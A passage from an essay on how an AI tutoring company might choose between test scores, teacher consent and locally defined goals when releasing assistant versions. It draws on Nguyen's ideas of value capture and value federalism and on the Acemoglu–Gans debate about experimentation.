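Nguyen's argument also applies to what the assistant shows pupils. He compares grades with written feedback, which can address what matters for a particular student, such as a future nurse or a future lawyer. If the assistant displays a running score, pupils may start to work for it. The company could show pupils only comments and keep its measurements for staff. This would reduce the risk of value capture for the pupils but not for the staff.

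### Where the positions conflict

The company can require both a higher test score and the teachers' consent, so Drill would still need that consent even though it has the best score. The conflict is over Coach, which most teachers prefer although its pupils score a point below those who use the current assistant. A strict rule that every release must raise the score would block Coach. People who trust the teachers would release it, at least to some schools, and accept that they can't yet prove it is better. A delayed test could settle this case, but somebody has to decide whether to release Coach before the results arrive.

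A deeper disagreement is over whether all schools should share one definition of learning. A company that compares versions across a thousand schools needs the same measure in each. Nguyen favours what he calls *value federalism*, in which people pursue some values at a large scale and leave others to communities or individuals. A country might set a common standard for arithmetic while each school decides what it means by curiosity. A developer could follow this approach by optimising only for the shared part, but would then have to stop the loop from improving that part at the expense of the parts that schools define for themselves.

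Acemoglu and Gans disagree about how much freedom to allow before anyone knows the risks, and a better metric would not resolve their disagreement. A company could follow Gans by letting schools try its AI assistant in any subject and fixing problems as they appear, or follow Acemoglu by adding a subject only once the company had a sound measure for it.

Different approaches mostly suit different tasks. A number is enough to measure how well a system identifies verses in a recording, provided the test cases are held out and varied. A rubric is better for open medical questions, with doctors checking both the grader and the finished system. Advice on whether to forgive a friend is poorly suited to any optimisation target, because two people in the same quarrel may reasonably want different things from it.
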